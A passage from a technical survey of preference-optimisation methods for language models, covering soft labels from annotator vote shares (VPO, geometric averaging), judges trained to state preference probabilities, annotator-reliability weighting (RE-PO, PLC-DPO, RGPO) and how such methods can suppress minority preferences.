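If p̂ is the vote share, this loss equals DPO's average loss over a pair's votes when each vote gets its own row, so both are minimized at the same margin. The only difference is that using one row per vote makes a pair with ten votes count ten times as much as a pair with one, while soft labels weight every pair equally.

The same formula describes label smoothing. Conservative DPO replaces p̂ with 1 − ε and uses one ε for the whole dataset, while soft labels set ε separately for each pair. With three votes per pair, ε is 0.33 after a two-to-one vote and 0 after a unanimous one.

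Even single votes lead to the same target on average. A random annotator picks A with probability p*, so the expected loss on one vote is the soft-label loss at p*. A network that pools many similar pairs could learn p* from single votes but not from majority labels, which make the target more extreme as the panel grows. When p* is 0.6, a panel of three favours A 65% of the time and a panel of nine 73% of the time. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the pooled network would settle at odds for A of about 450 to 1 with panels of three and 25,000 to 1 with panels of nine, instead of 58 to 1.

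### VPO adds imaginary votes

Raw vote shares don't help with unanimous panels, because three votes to nothing gives a label of 1 and a margin without a limit. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO* (vote-based preference optimisation), treat p* as unknown and start from a prior, a distribution over its possible values. Their prior is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to c. At c = 1 it is uniform, so every value of p* is equally likely before anyone votes. After v₁ votes for A and v₂ for B, the mean of the updated distribution is

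$$\hat\theta = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

This amounts to adding c imaginary votes to each side. The estimate has the smallest expected squared error if the prior is right, and VPO uses it as the soft label. The odds below assume c = 1, β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to generate either response.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share | VPO label | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
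| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 58 to 1 |
| 20–10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | About 640 to 1 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | About 1 million to 1 |
| 30–0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | About 820 trillion to 1 |

The labels now depend on how many people voted as well as on how they split. The odds remain enormous for clear votes because β still magnifies every label. With the same labels, IPO at τ = 0.1 gives odds of 20 to 1 for a 3–0 vote and 2.7 to 1 for a 2–1 vote.

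Cho, Park and Lee chose c by trial. Another way is to set c from how often annotators agree, because under this prior two random annotators agree with probability (c + 1)/(2c + 1), which is 67% at c = 1. The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to c of about 0.6 and would turn a 3–0 vote into a label of 0.86.

### Upvotes and machine scores in place of votes

One dataset in VPO's experiments came from Reddit, where a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one. Under a post about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. DPO treats the pair with scores of 101 and 9 the same as the pair with 15 and 14, while VPO labels them 0.91 and 0.52. But a score of 101 could mean 100 upvotes and no downvotes, or 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes. No panel voted on the pairs in any of VPO's experiments, and Reddit's voters didn't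 have to compare one comment with another.

The other dataset was UltraFeedback. Cho, Park and Lee counted a GPT-4 score of s as 2^s votes, so scores of 9 and 8 became 512 votes to 256. Adding the two imaginary votes to these 768 hardly changes the label, which is about 0.67 for almost any gap of one point. This experiment therefore tests soft labels but not the correction for small panels.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses to 805 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting models. The table gives win rates in percent.

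| Model and data | DPO | Conservative DPO, ε = 0.3 | DPO with VPO | IPO | IPO with VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit | 55.9 | 49.6 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, Reddit | 32.7 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B, UltraFeedback | 53.9 | – | 56.9 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

VPO made a large difference only for LLaMA, where ordinary DPO had left the model much worse than it was before training. A fixed smoothing rate of 0.3, which ignores the votes, recovered most of that loss. The other gains are three points or less and are hard to trust. Pythia's win rate on the Reddit data fell from 57.1% to 49.1% when c was lowered from 1 to 0.3, although this barely changes the labels. Even with scores of 2 against 1, the label rises only from 0.60 to 0.64. The drop is more likely due to variation between training runs, which could also explain the smaller gains.

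There is better evidence that VPO shifts learning toward clear pairs. In UltraFeedback, responses that won clearly were little more than half as long as those that won narrowly, and DPO with VPO produced responses half as long as those from ordinary DPO.

### Geometric averaging scales the margin

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the soft label differently. They replace the chosen response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^p̂ π(B)^(1−p̂), and swap the weights for the rejected response. They ignore the normalising constants. Taking logarithms multiplies the margin by p̂ − (1 − p̂), so the loss becomes

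$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{geo}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p - 1)\,h\big)$$

The factor is 0.9 for a label of 0.95, 0.1 for a label of 0.55, and zero for a tie, so a tied pair has no effect on training. Cross-entropy on a label of 0.5 instead pulls the model back toward the reference model's odds, which Furuta and colleagues consider unnecessary if both responses are good.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin wider, leaving out the common factor β. VPO uses c = 1, and geometric averaging uses the raw vote share.

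| Scaled margin βh | DPO, either vote | VPO, 3–0 | VPO, 2–1 | Geometric, 3–0 | Geometric, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

At the start of training, cross-entropy and geometric averaging give identical updates if they use the same label, since both push with strength p̂ − ½. The push from cross-entropy falls to zero at a finite margin and reverses beyond it. Geometric averaging never reverses, so it keeps widening the margin without limit for any majority, however narrow.

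Geometric averaging even pushes the 2–1 pair harder than the 3–0 pair once βh passes about 2.1, because the loss multiplies the divided pair's margin by one third. With enough training steps on separate pairs, the divided vote would produce the wider margin. The vote share therefore controls how fast a preference grows at first, but training must stop early to keep the divided pair's margin from overtaking the unanimous pair's.

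### The better predictor wrote worse responses

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, with labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They prompted PaLM 2-L to choose the better of two responses and used the probabilities it assigned to the two answers as labels, averaged over both orders of presentation. Most labels on the standard datasets were above 0.95, so they built closer pairs by pairing the winning responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also built a dataset of plans for everyday activities, such as seeing a film.

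PaLM 2-L also judged the results. These are the percentages of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's response to GPT-4's:

| Task | Starting model | DPO | Cross-entropy on soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 5.7 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Harmless dialogue | 31.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Everyday plans | 24.5 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |

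Geometric averaging performed best on all four tasks. Cross-entropy did no better than discarding the soft labels, and it did far worse on plans, even though the model trained with it on plans was the best on average at predicting which response the judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy at this prediction fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to 62–66% on pairs with responses from other models.

Furuta and colleagues attribute this result to generating responses at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token. A model can represent preferences accurately and still have its most probable response in a region of low reward, if the reference model strongly favoured that region. DPO exaggerates preferences enough to move the most probable response out of that region.

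A smaller β would exaggerate them too. Furuta and colleagues plot a comparison of β values for DPO and geometric averaging but not for cross-entropy, so the soft labels may simply have needed a smaller β. That would also fit VPO's results. DPO on Reddit data had made LLaMA worse, and a finite target protected against this, whereas DPO improved PaLM 2-XS a great deal, and a finite target limited the improvement.

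### Training a judge to state p*

An automated judge usually names a winner. Li and colleagues trained judges to write down p* instead. Where each pair had ten labels, they used supervised fine-tuning on text that contained the vote share. Where each pair had one label, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - (q - y)^2$$

Here q is the probability the judge writes and y is the vote, 1 or 0. An answer without a readable number earns nothing. Averaged over random voters, the reward is

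$$1 - (q - p^*)^2 - p^*(1-p^*)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the judge's average reward is highest when it writes q = p*. If p* is 0.6, writing 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while writing 1 earns 0.60. Rules with this property are called strictly proper scoring rules. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

The table gives the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share of ten labels on 1,000 test pairs, and how often the judge agrees with the majority. Temperature scaling adjusts an untrained judge's confidence with a single fitted number.

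| Judge | Gemma-2-9B, error | Agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B, error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a probability | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.182 | 67.2% |
| Untrained, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuned on vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.114 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, squared reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.089 | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.119 | 82.4% |

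The squared reward cut the error by 39% for Gemma and 51% for Qwen compared with asking for a probability. For Gemma, temperature scaling had a lower error than two of the trained judges in the table, although Li and colleagues write that their methods beat every baseline on every measure. The best judge's squared error of 0.076 means that it typically missed the vote share by 28 points. Sampling error in the ten-label shares can account for at most 0.025 of that 0.076.

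The trained judges were much less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders 90% of the time after training with the squared reward, up from 50%. Part of this gain probably comes from the training data, which contained every pair in both orders.

### Many single labels against fewer vote shares

Judges trained on 50,000 single labels did better than judges trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, which Li and colleagues attribute to varied prompts. But the training methods differed too, since the first group was trained with reinforcement learning and the second with supervised fine-tuning.

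A further experiment partly separates the effect of the data from the effect of the method. Li and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with vote shares, and it still did worse than the Qwen judge trained, also by reinforcement learning, on 50,000 single labels. Nobody tried supervised fine-tuning on the 50,000 single labels, and the experiment covers only one model.

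Another limitation is that Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied all the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. Six specialists, such as a safety advocate and a "concision champion", each had 10% of the votes, and an everyday user had the other 40%. The judges therefore learned the preferences of one model following seven instructions. Disagreements among the labels come largely from those instructions, and errors that Gemini makes in every role look like consensus.

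The Gemma judge trained with the squared reward agreed with the majority of three human experts on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This measures only which response the judge picks, so it doesn't show whether six in ten people prefer a response when the judge gives it a probability of 0.6. Li and colleagues also compared predicted and human win rates for two versions of Gemma on 900 prompts. The trained judges' predictions were closer to the human win rates than the untrained judges' were, but the best was still seven points off.

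### Three votes still make a noisy label

A soft label built from three votes is an estimate with a large error. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for three ways of turning three votes into a label.

| Label | p* = 0.6 | p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner (0 or 1) | 48 | 18 |
| Vote share | 28 | 17 |
| VPO, c = 1 | 17 | 19 |

Soft labels are much more accurate on close pairs but make almost no difference on lopsided ones, where VPO's imaginary votes pull the label too far toward one half. Soft labels don't change how often the panel favours the less popular response, but they limit how strongly the model learns the wrong preference. After a 1–2 vote, VPO settles at 58 to 1 in the wrong direction, whereas the majority label sets no limit.

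A judge trained on many pairs can reduce this error further by using information from similar pairs, but any biases it has learned will affect its estimates.

### A vote share does not measure how much people care

Even an exact p* doesn't measure how strong people's preferences are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information costs 80% of users one point of benefit and gives the other 20% a gain of 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the vote share for including it is 0.2. At β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, DPO with an exact soft label would omit the information about a million times for each time it included it.

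Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Preference training does rank them correctly if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks that condition because the grant matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. They acknowledge that counting strength of preference risks letting a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome for everyone.

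### Rankings that suit no group

When a prompt has three or more responses, training also has to combine votes on different pairs into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for the scores implied by DPO. More accurate vote shares only bring the learned ranking closer to the ranking by Borda count.

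One of their examples has three equally large groups of readers. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second reverses the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. At β = 0.1, DPO favours the medium summary over each of the others by only about 1.14 to 1, while maximising average value would favour each of the others over the medium one by 28 to 1.

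Shirali and colleagues found a real case in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four answers. Borda count ranked the third answer on the scale highest, although every group ranked it only second or third. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative put a different answer on top. Respondents were answering for themselves, not choosing a response for everyone, so the survey illustrates the voting rule rather than its effect on a language model.

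A compromise that is nobody's favourite may be a fair outcome, but a ranking that depends on which alternatives the developer happened to sample is harder to defend. In another of their examples, raising a third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's order of the other two, though nobody's opinion has changed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

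### Asking for more than a winner

Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might prefer the correct arithmetic answer over the wrong one more strongly than they prefer one sentence about Canberra over another. The loss trains the margin on the arithmetic pair to exceed the current margin on the Canberra pair. In tests with comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's machine scores, one version predicted held-out preferences about eight points more accurately than the next best method, even though a competing method used the score gaps themselves. Another way of sampling the comparisons gave worse predictions but better responses. The answers can show which preferences matter more to one person, but not whether the Pell Grant matters more to one student than its absence does to another.

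Knowing who cast each vote also helps. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same person. If every group labels every pair of responses, they can recover the policy that maximises average value, but their loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no direct loss can use the remaining pairs and still be correct in the limit of unlimited data. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more compute and storage.

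One vote per person cannot distinguish firm opponents from people who waver. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that it also hides how many people were indifferent and picked a response only because they had to. They credit a 2025 paper by Chidambaram and colleagues with showing that binary choices generally cannot reveal how preferences vary between people. An option to abstain measures indifference. Repeated questions measure lasting disagreement through a simple identity:

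$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_h)$$

The left side is how often two annotators disagree minus how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer, and p_h is each person's probability of picking A. The difference is 50 percentage points when half the annotators always pick A and half never do, and zero when everyone has the same probability of picking A. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. Their guarantee for classifying a single pair requires about 61,000 ordinary votes at a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, so a developer would have to pool similar pairs.

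Reward models that predict a spread of scores, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, can be used to act on disagreement without identifying the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment ranked the harmful response higher for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The rate fell to 13.4% with a model that predicted a distribution of scores and ranked responses by a very low point in that distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the low end lets whichever group objects most rule out a response, which is more suitable for dangerous requests than for matters of taste.

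### A 60–40 target does not produce 60–40 answers

A soft label of 0.6 sets σ(βh), the preference implied by the model's margin, but not how often the model writes each response. Counting only responses A and B, that frequency also depends on β and on the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model writes A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. In the career example, the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to write B, so with a label of 0.6 and β = 1, the trained model would write A only 17% of the time. At temperature zero, the model gives the same response every time.

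A developer who wants a model to match the share of votes needs an objective designed for that. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, SPO, as a set of soft preference objectives for matching the distribution of experts' preferences.

Matching the proportions is often the wrong goal for an assistant. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a model that always writes A gives 60% of users the answer they prefer. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, without knowing who is asking, does so for only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Random variation helps when the purpose is to simulate a population or show a range of answers. When users are deciding between a gold and a silver necklace, a short answer that offers more detail on request would serve both groups better than choosing at random between two fixed responses.

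## Weighting and filtering labels by estimated reliability

A vote share counts every annotator equally, even if one reads both responses carefully and another clicks at random. Several methods instead estimate how reliable each label is and give doubtful labels less influence on training. Preference pairs have no known correct label to check against, so the estimate must come from either other annotators' votes or the predictions of the language model being trained.

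### Finding the reliable annotator without an answer key

The use of other people's votes goes back to a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who estimated observers' error rates together with the correct answers. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks response A, and two annotators who are right 60% of the time pick B. A majority vote chooses B. But if neither response was favoured beforehand and the annotators err independently, the odds that A is better are

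$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 9 \times \frac{4}{9} = 4$$

to 1. It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the stronger one.

Agreement rates can reveal who the stronger annotator is. In this example, the strong annotator agrees with each weak one on 58% of pairs, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.16 and 0.04. If q is the strong annotator's chance of being right, then

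$$(2q-1)^2 = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

which gives q = 0.9. With many annotators, Dawid and Skene's approach uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first calculates how likely each answer is to be correct, given the current reliabilities. The second recalculates each annotator's reliability from how often they gave the probable answer.

The same agreement rates would arise if the three annotators were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so the method has to assume that annotators are mostly right. It also needs many votes, because agreement rates of 58% and 52% are hard to distinguish with only a few. MultiPref's 227 annotators cast an average of about 184 votes each.

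### RE-PO uses the model as the second opinion

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies EM to preference training. It assumes that every pair has a noise-free preference and that each annotator's label matches it with probability η, that annotator's reliability. The method compares each label with the language model's preference instead of other annotators' labels, so it works even with one label per pair.

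The first step calculates the probability w that a label is correct. With the DPO loss, the model's probability for the recorded preference is σ(βh), and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = e^{\beta h} \times \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

At the start of training, h is zero, so w equals the annotator's reliability, η. If η is 0.9 and the model later reaches βh = −2 on the pair, the odds fall from 9 to 1.2, and w falls from 0.9 to 0.55.

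The second step updates the language model with w as a soft label, using the same cross-entropy loss as for vote shares. The third step sets each annotator's reliability, η, to the average w of their labels. In practice, RE-PO processes small batches, so it moves η a tenth of the way toward the batch average with each batch. All reliabilities start at 0.9.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes the margin wider when η is 0.9, leaving out the common factor β.

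| Scaled margin βh | w | RE-PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

When η is above one half, RE-PO pushes the model toward the given label even if w is low, although Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses the direction of training. The push equals w − σ(βh), which stays positive in this case because w is calculated from the same model that it then trains. RE-PO therefore almost ignores a suspicious label from a trusted annotator, and only training on other pairs can turn the model against that label. These updates follow the gradient of the exact flip likelihood, which Chowdhury and colleagues rejected without testing, but RE-PO learns a separate flip rate for each annotator.

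In one of the paper's examples, the "rejected" response was plainly better. The prompt asked for the topic of a text about a South Korean historical film, given only as a number from 1 to 14. The rejected response gave the correct number, 13, and a short explanation. The chosen response also began with 13 but then invented a long series of further questions and answers, several of them wrong. RE-PO gave the label a 3.7% chance of being correct. The example comes from data built on UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers don't report how often labels with such low values are actually wrong.

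### RE-PO's results on MultiPref

MultiPref records which of its 227 annotators gave each label, so Cao and colleagues could estimate each annotator's reliability. Most of the estimates were close to 1, but some were much lower. Replacing DPO with RE-PO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral-7B. With DeepSeek as the judge instead, the gains were 4.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.7 for Mistral-7B.

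The experiment didn't include a run with a single reliability shared by all annotators, so it doesn't show that knowing who the annotators were helped. On the UltraFeedback-based data, which don't identify annotators, RE-PO used a single shared reliability and gained 7.0 points for Mistral and 3.3 for Llama. Across four training losses and two models, RE-PO beat the ordinary loss in all eight combinations and label smoothing in six.

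The largest gain also depends on the initial reliability setting. Mistral scored 28.5 with DPO. With RE-PO, it scored 35.5 when reliabilities started at 0.9, but only 30.9 when they started at 0.99 and 31.1 at 0.75. Cao and colleagues report the setting with the best length-controlled score on this benchmark.

*PLC-DPO*, a later paper by another team, reported less favourable results for RE-PO. It tested six methods on 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and RE-PO won 49.2% of its comparisons with DPO on average, slightly worse than no correction.

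### PLC-DPO adds a state for pairs with no clear winner

RE-PO treats each label as either right or wrong, which doesn't fit the two sentences about Canberra. PLC-DPO divides each pair's weight among clean, flip and tie states. The clean state uses the DPO loss, and the flip state uses the same loss with the two responses swapped. The tie state uses a loss that is lowest when the margin is zero, which pulls the model's odds between the two responses back toward the reference model's.

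To set the weights, the method subtracts a running average from the pair's scaled margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result z supports the clean state, a low one supports the flip state, and one near zero leaves room for a tie:

$$\text{clean: } \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flip: } -\frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tie: } -\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

The method adds a fixed starting preference to each score and converts the three scores into weights that sum to one. The τ's control how sharply the weights respond. Because z measures a pair against the average, a pair can be weighted toward the flip state even when the model favors the labeled response, if it does so less strongly than average. In a test that flipped labels on hard pairs, the average flip weight was 0.27 when only 5% of labels were flipped and 0.47 when 30% were. The researchers warn that the weights are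 training signals, not calibrated probabilities.

PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, while the next best method won 55.5%. Its advantage came from two of the four datasets, UltraFeedback and HH Golden, where it averaged 60.7% and 74.3%. It averaged 50.6% and 50.2% on the other two, which the researchers describe as comparatively clean. When they flipped 30% of the labels in those two, its win rates averaged 72.3% and 69.5% across three benchmarks.

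The tie state contributed little. Removing it lowered the average win rate of a small Qwen model from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. These weights are in the right order, but the other two states still held nine tenths of the weight, on average, for pairs that most annotators called a tie.

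PLC-DPO was still robust to ties. When the researchers replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO beat DPO in 68.5% of comparisons, while RE-PO beat DPO in 51.6%. The tie weight was only slightly higher on these equal pairs than on the others (0.094 against 0.084), while the flip weight differed more (0.194 against 0.127). Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from clean and flip updates partly cancelling each other.

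### Consistency among reliable annotators

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses several votes per pair, as Dawid and Skene did. Its method, RGPO, estimates a three-by-three table for each annotator, which gives the probability of each vote (A, B or tie) for each true preference (A, B or tie). The method can thus distinguish an annotator who calls too many ties from one who picks the wrong winner. An annotator's reliability is the average probability of a correct vote across the three true preferences.

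EM estimates the tables and the true preferences together before preference training begins. RGPO then discards the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives each remaining pair a consistency weight. If a share P of the reliability among non-tied votes supports A, the consistency is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The final weight, ½(1 + tanh s) in the main setting, runs from 0.50 to 0.88. An evenly split pair thus still counts for 57% as much as a unanimous one.

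The two parts can conflict. In the example with one strong and two weak annotators, EM gives A odds of 4 to 1. The consistency formula adds the reliabilities directly, which gives 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, so the pair looks almost evenly split and gets nearly the lowest weight.

With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 35.6 to 38.3 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score by 1.1 points but lowered its Arena-Hard win rate by 1.1 points. Qwen trained with SimPO had the largest gain on MultiPref, from 73.1 to 80.1.

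Most of Llama's gain came from the EM labels. Its AlpacaEval score was 37.5 without the consistency weights and 35.8 without the reliability estimates. But EM also increased the share of MultiPref pairs counted as ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Removing contested pairs might have helped even without estimates of who was reliable. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on the annotators' stated confidence, which scored 36.1, but not with one that drops pairs with split votes.

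HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. RGPO still raised Llama's score by three points with DPO. The researchers take this as evidence that a rating's position in the order carries information about the annotator. It could equally mean that much of the benefit doesn't depend on identifying annotators.

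### Weights from a second optimisation loop

A developer can learn the formula for the weights instead of fixing it in advance. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) train a small network that takes the two responses' implicit DPO scores and produces a weight between 0 and 1. An inner loop trains the language model on the weighted pairs, and an outer loop adjusts the network so that the updated language model does better on a second objective.

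That objective is usually the loss on a small set of trustworthy labels. Qu and colleagues avoid needing such labels by translating each prompt into Chinese and back, which rewords it but should leave the preference unchanged. If the model is at least 60% confident about the original pair, the outer loop rewards it for making the same choice with the reworded prompt. The method finds how each pair's weight affects this objective by moving the model slightly in both directions along the objective's gradient and measuring how the pair's loss changes.

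They trained Llama-2-7B on data with randomly flipped labels and had GPT-5.1 compare its responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of wins, counting ties as non-wins, and the average learned weight for correct and flipped labels. The fixed formula uses σ(βh) as the weight.

| Task and flip rate | Dr. DPO | Fixed formula | Learned weights | Weight, correct | Weight, flipped |
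|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 55.4 | 55.0 | 61.6 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Summaries, 30% | 60.9 | 61.5 | 61.1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Summaries, 40% | 49.6 | 49.4 | 61.1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue, 20% | 60.5 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue, 30% | 60.6 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue, 40% | 39.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The fixed formula makes the push proportional to σ(βh)σ(−βh), as ROPO's bounded term does, and its results are close to Dr. DPO's. The learned weights did much better in three of the six settings. In the other three, they led the better alternative by at most 2.5 points or not at all. A version whose outer loop used trustworthy labels did no better overall.

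The weights distinguish correct labels from flipped ones less well as noise increases, and they barely distinguish them when 40% of the dialogue labels are flipped. The trained model still beat DPO at that noise level, winning 41% of comparisons and losing 17%, so part of the benefit must come from something other than finding the flipped labels. The results are also sensitive to the confidence threshold. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% lowered the win rate from 61.6% to 50.9%, a bigger change than the method's lead over Dr. DPO.

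### Good responses that lose by chance

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) examines sampling error rather than labeling mistakes, such as when a good response appears in very few comparisons and happens to lose. The paper gives an example with three possible responses in which the starting model is already the best available. Training that model with DPO, IPO or SimPO has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more than a tenth of the reward scale, however large the dataset.

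Their method, POWER-DL, uses dynamic labels, which it updates during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the model. It also includes a separate safeguard against poor responses that win by chance. The full method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, but these figures don't isolate the effect of the dynamic labels. More recently, *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, since a rejected response can contain good passages.

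### When low reliability means an unusual taste

Dawid and Skene's approach measures reliability against a single correct answer. If people differ in taste, the majority's taste becomes the correct answer, and a careful annotator with a different taste gets a low reliability estimate.

Suppose 70% of annotators like long answers and 30% like short ones. On four fifths of the pairs, length doesn't matter and each annotator picks the better response 95% of the time. On the remaining fifth, each picks the length they like 95% of the time. With enough votes, EM estimates a reliability of 95% for the majority but 77% for the minority (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5%), even though the minority makes slips no more often than the majority.

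When one majority member and two minority members label a pair that differs only in length, the majority member's vote carries odds of 19 to 1 and the two minority votes together carry odds of 11 to 1, so the long answer wins. If we ignore slips, a single random vote favours the short answer on 30% of such pairs, and a simple majority of three favours it on 22%. With reliability weights, the short answer wins only when all three annotators belong to the minority, which happens on 2.7% of pairs.

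Under RE-PO, a minority member's estimated reliability depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 99% chance on the pairs where everyone agrees and correctly gives the short answer a 30% chance on the rest. The best-fitting reliability for a minority member is then 1, because the 30% already accounts for people who choose the short answer. If training has made the model overconfident, so that it gives the short answer only a 5% chance, the best-fitting reliability falls to 0.84.

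Annotators in the minority that prefers short answers fare worst if they label only pairs that differ in length. Even when the model's 30% probability of preferring the short answer is exactly right, each round of EM multiplies the odds that these annotators are reliable by 3/7. Starting from 9, the odds fall to 3.9, 1.7 and then 0.7. Once the odds are below 1, RE-PO treats a vote for the short answer as evidence for the long one. Cao and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated model recovers every annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that each person's labels, apart from errors, are random draws from the same population preference, which isn't true of someone with a settled minority taste.

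Huang and colleagues come closest to answering this objection. They write that their latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer" and only combines conflicting votes into a coherent signal. But in the same passage they describe it as the true difference in quality, and RGPO trains on its winner alone. They also traced the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may reflect neither carelessness nor taste. PLC-DPO's tie state could protect a minority by keeping the trained model near the reference model's odds on pairs that divide annotators, but the tie state gets hardly any more weight on those pairs than on others.

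Repeated questions measure carelessness better, because an annotator who gives the same unpopular answer twice is consistent. Filters that infer inconsistency indirectly can still remove a minority's views, as the experiment on harm ratings suggested.

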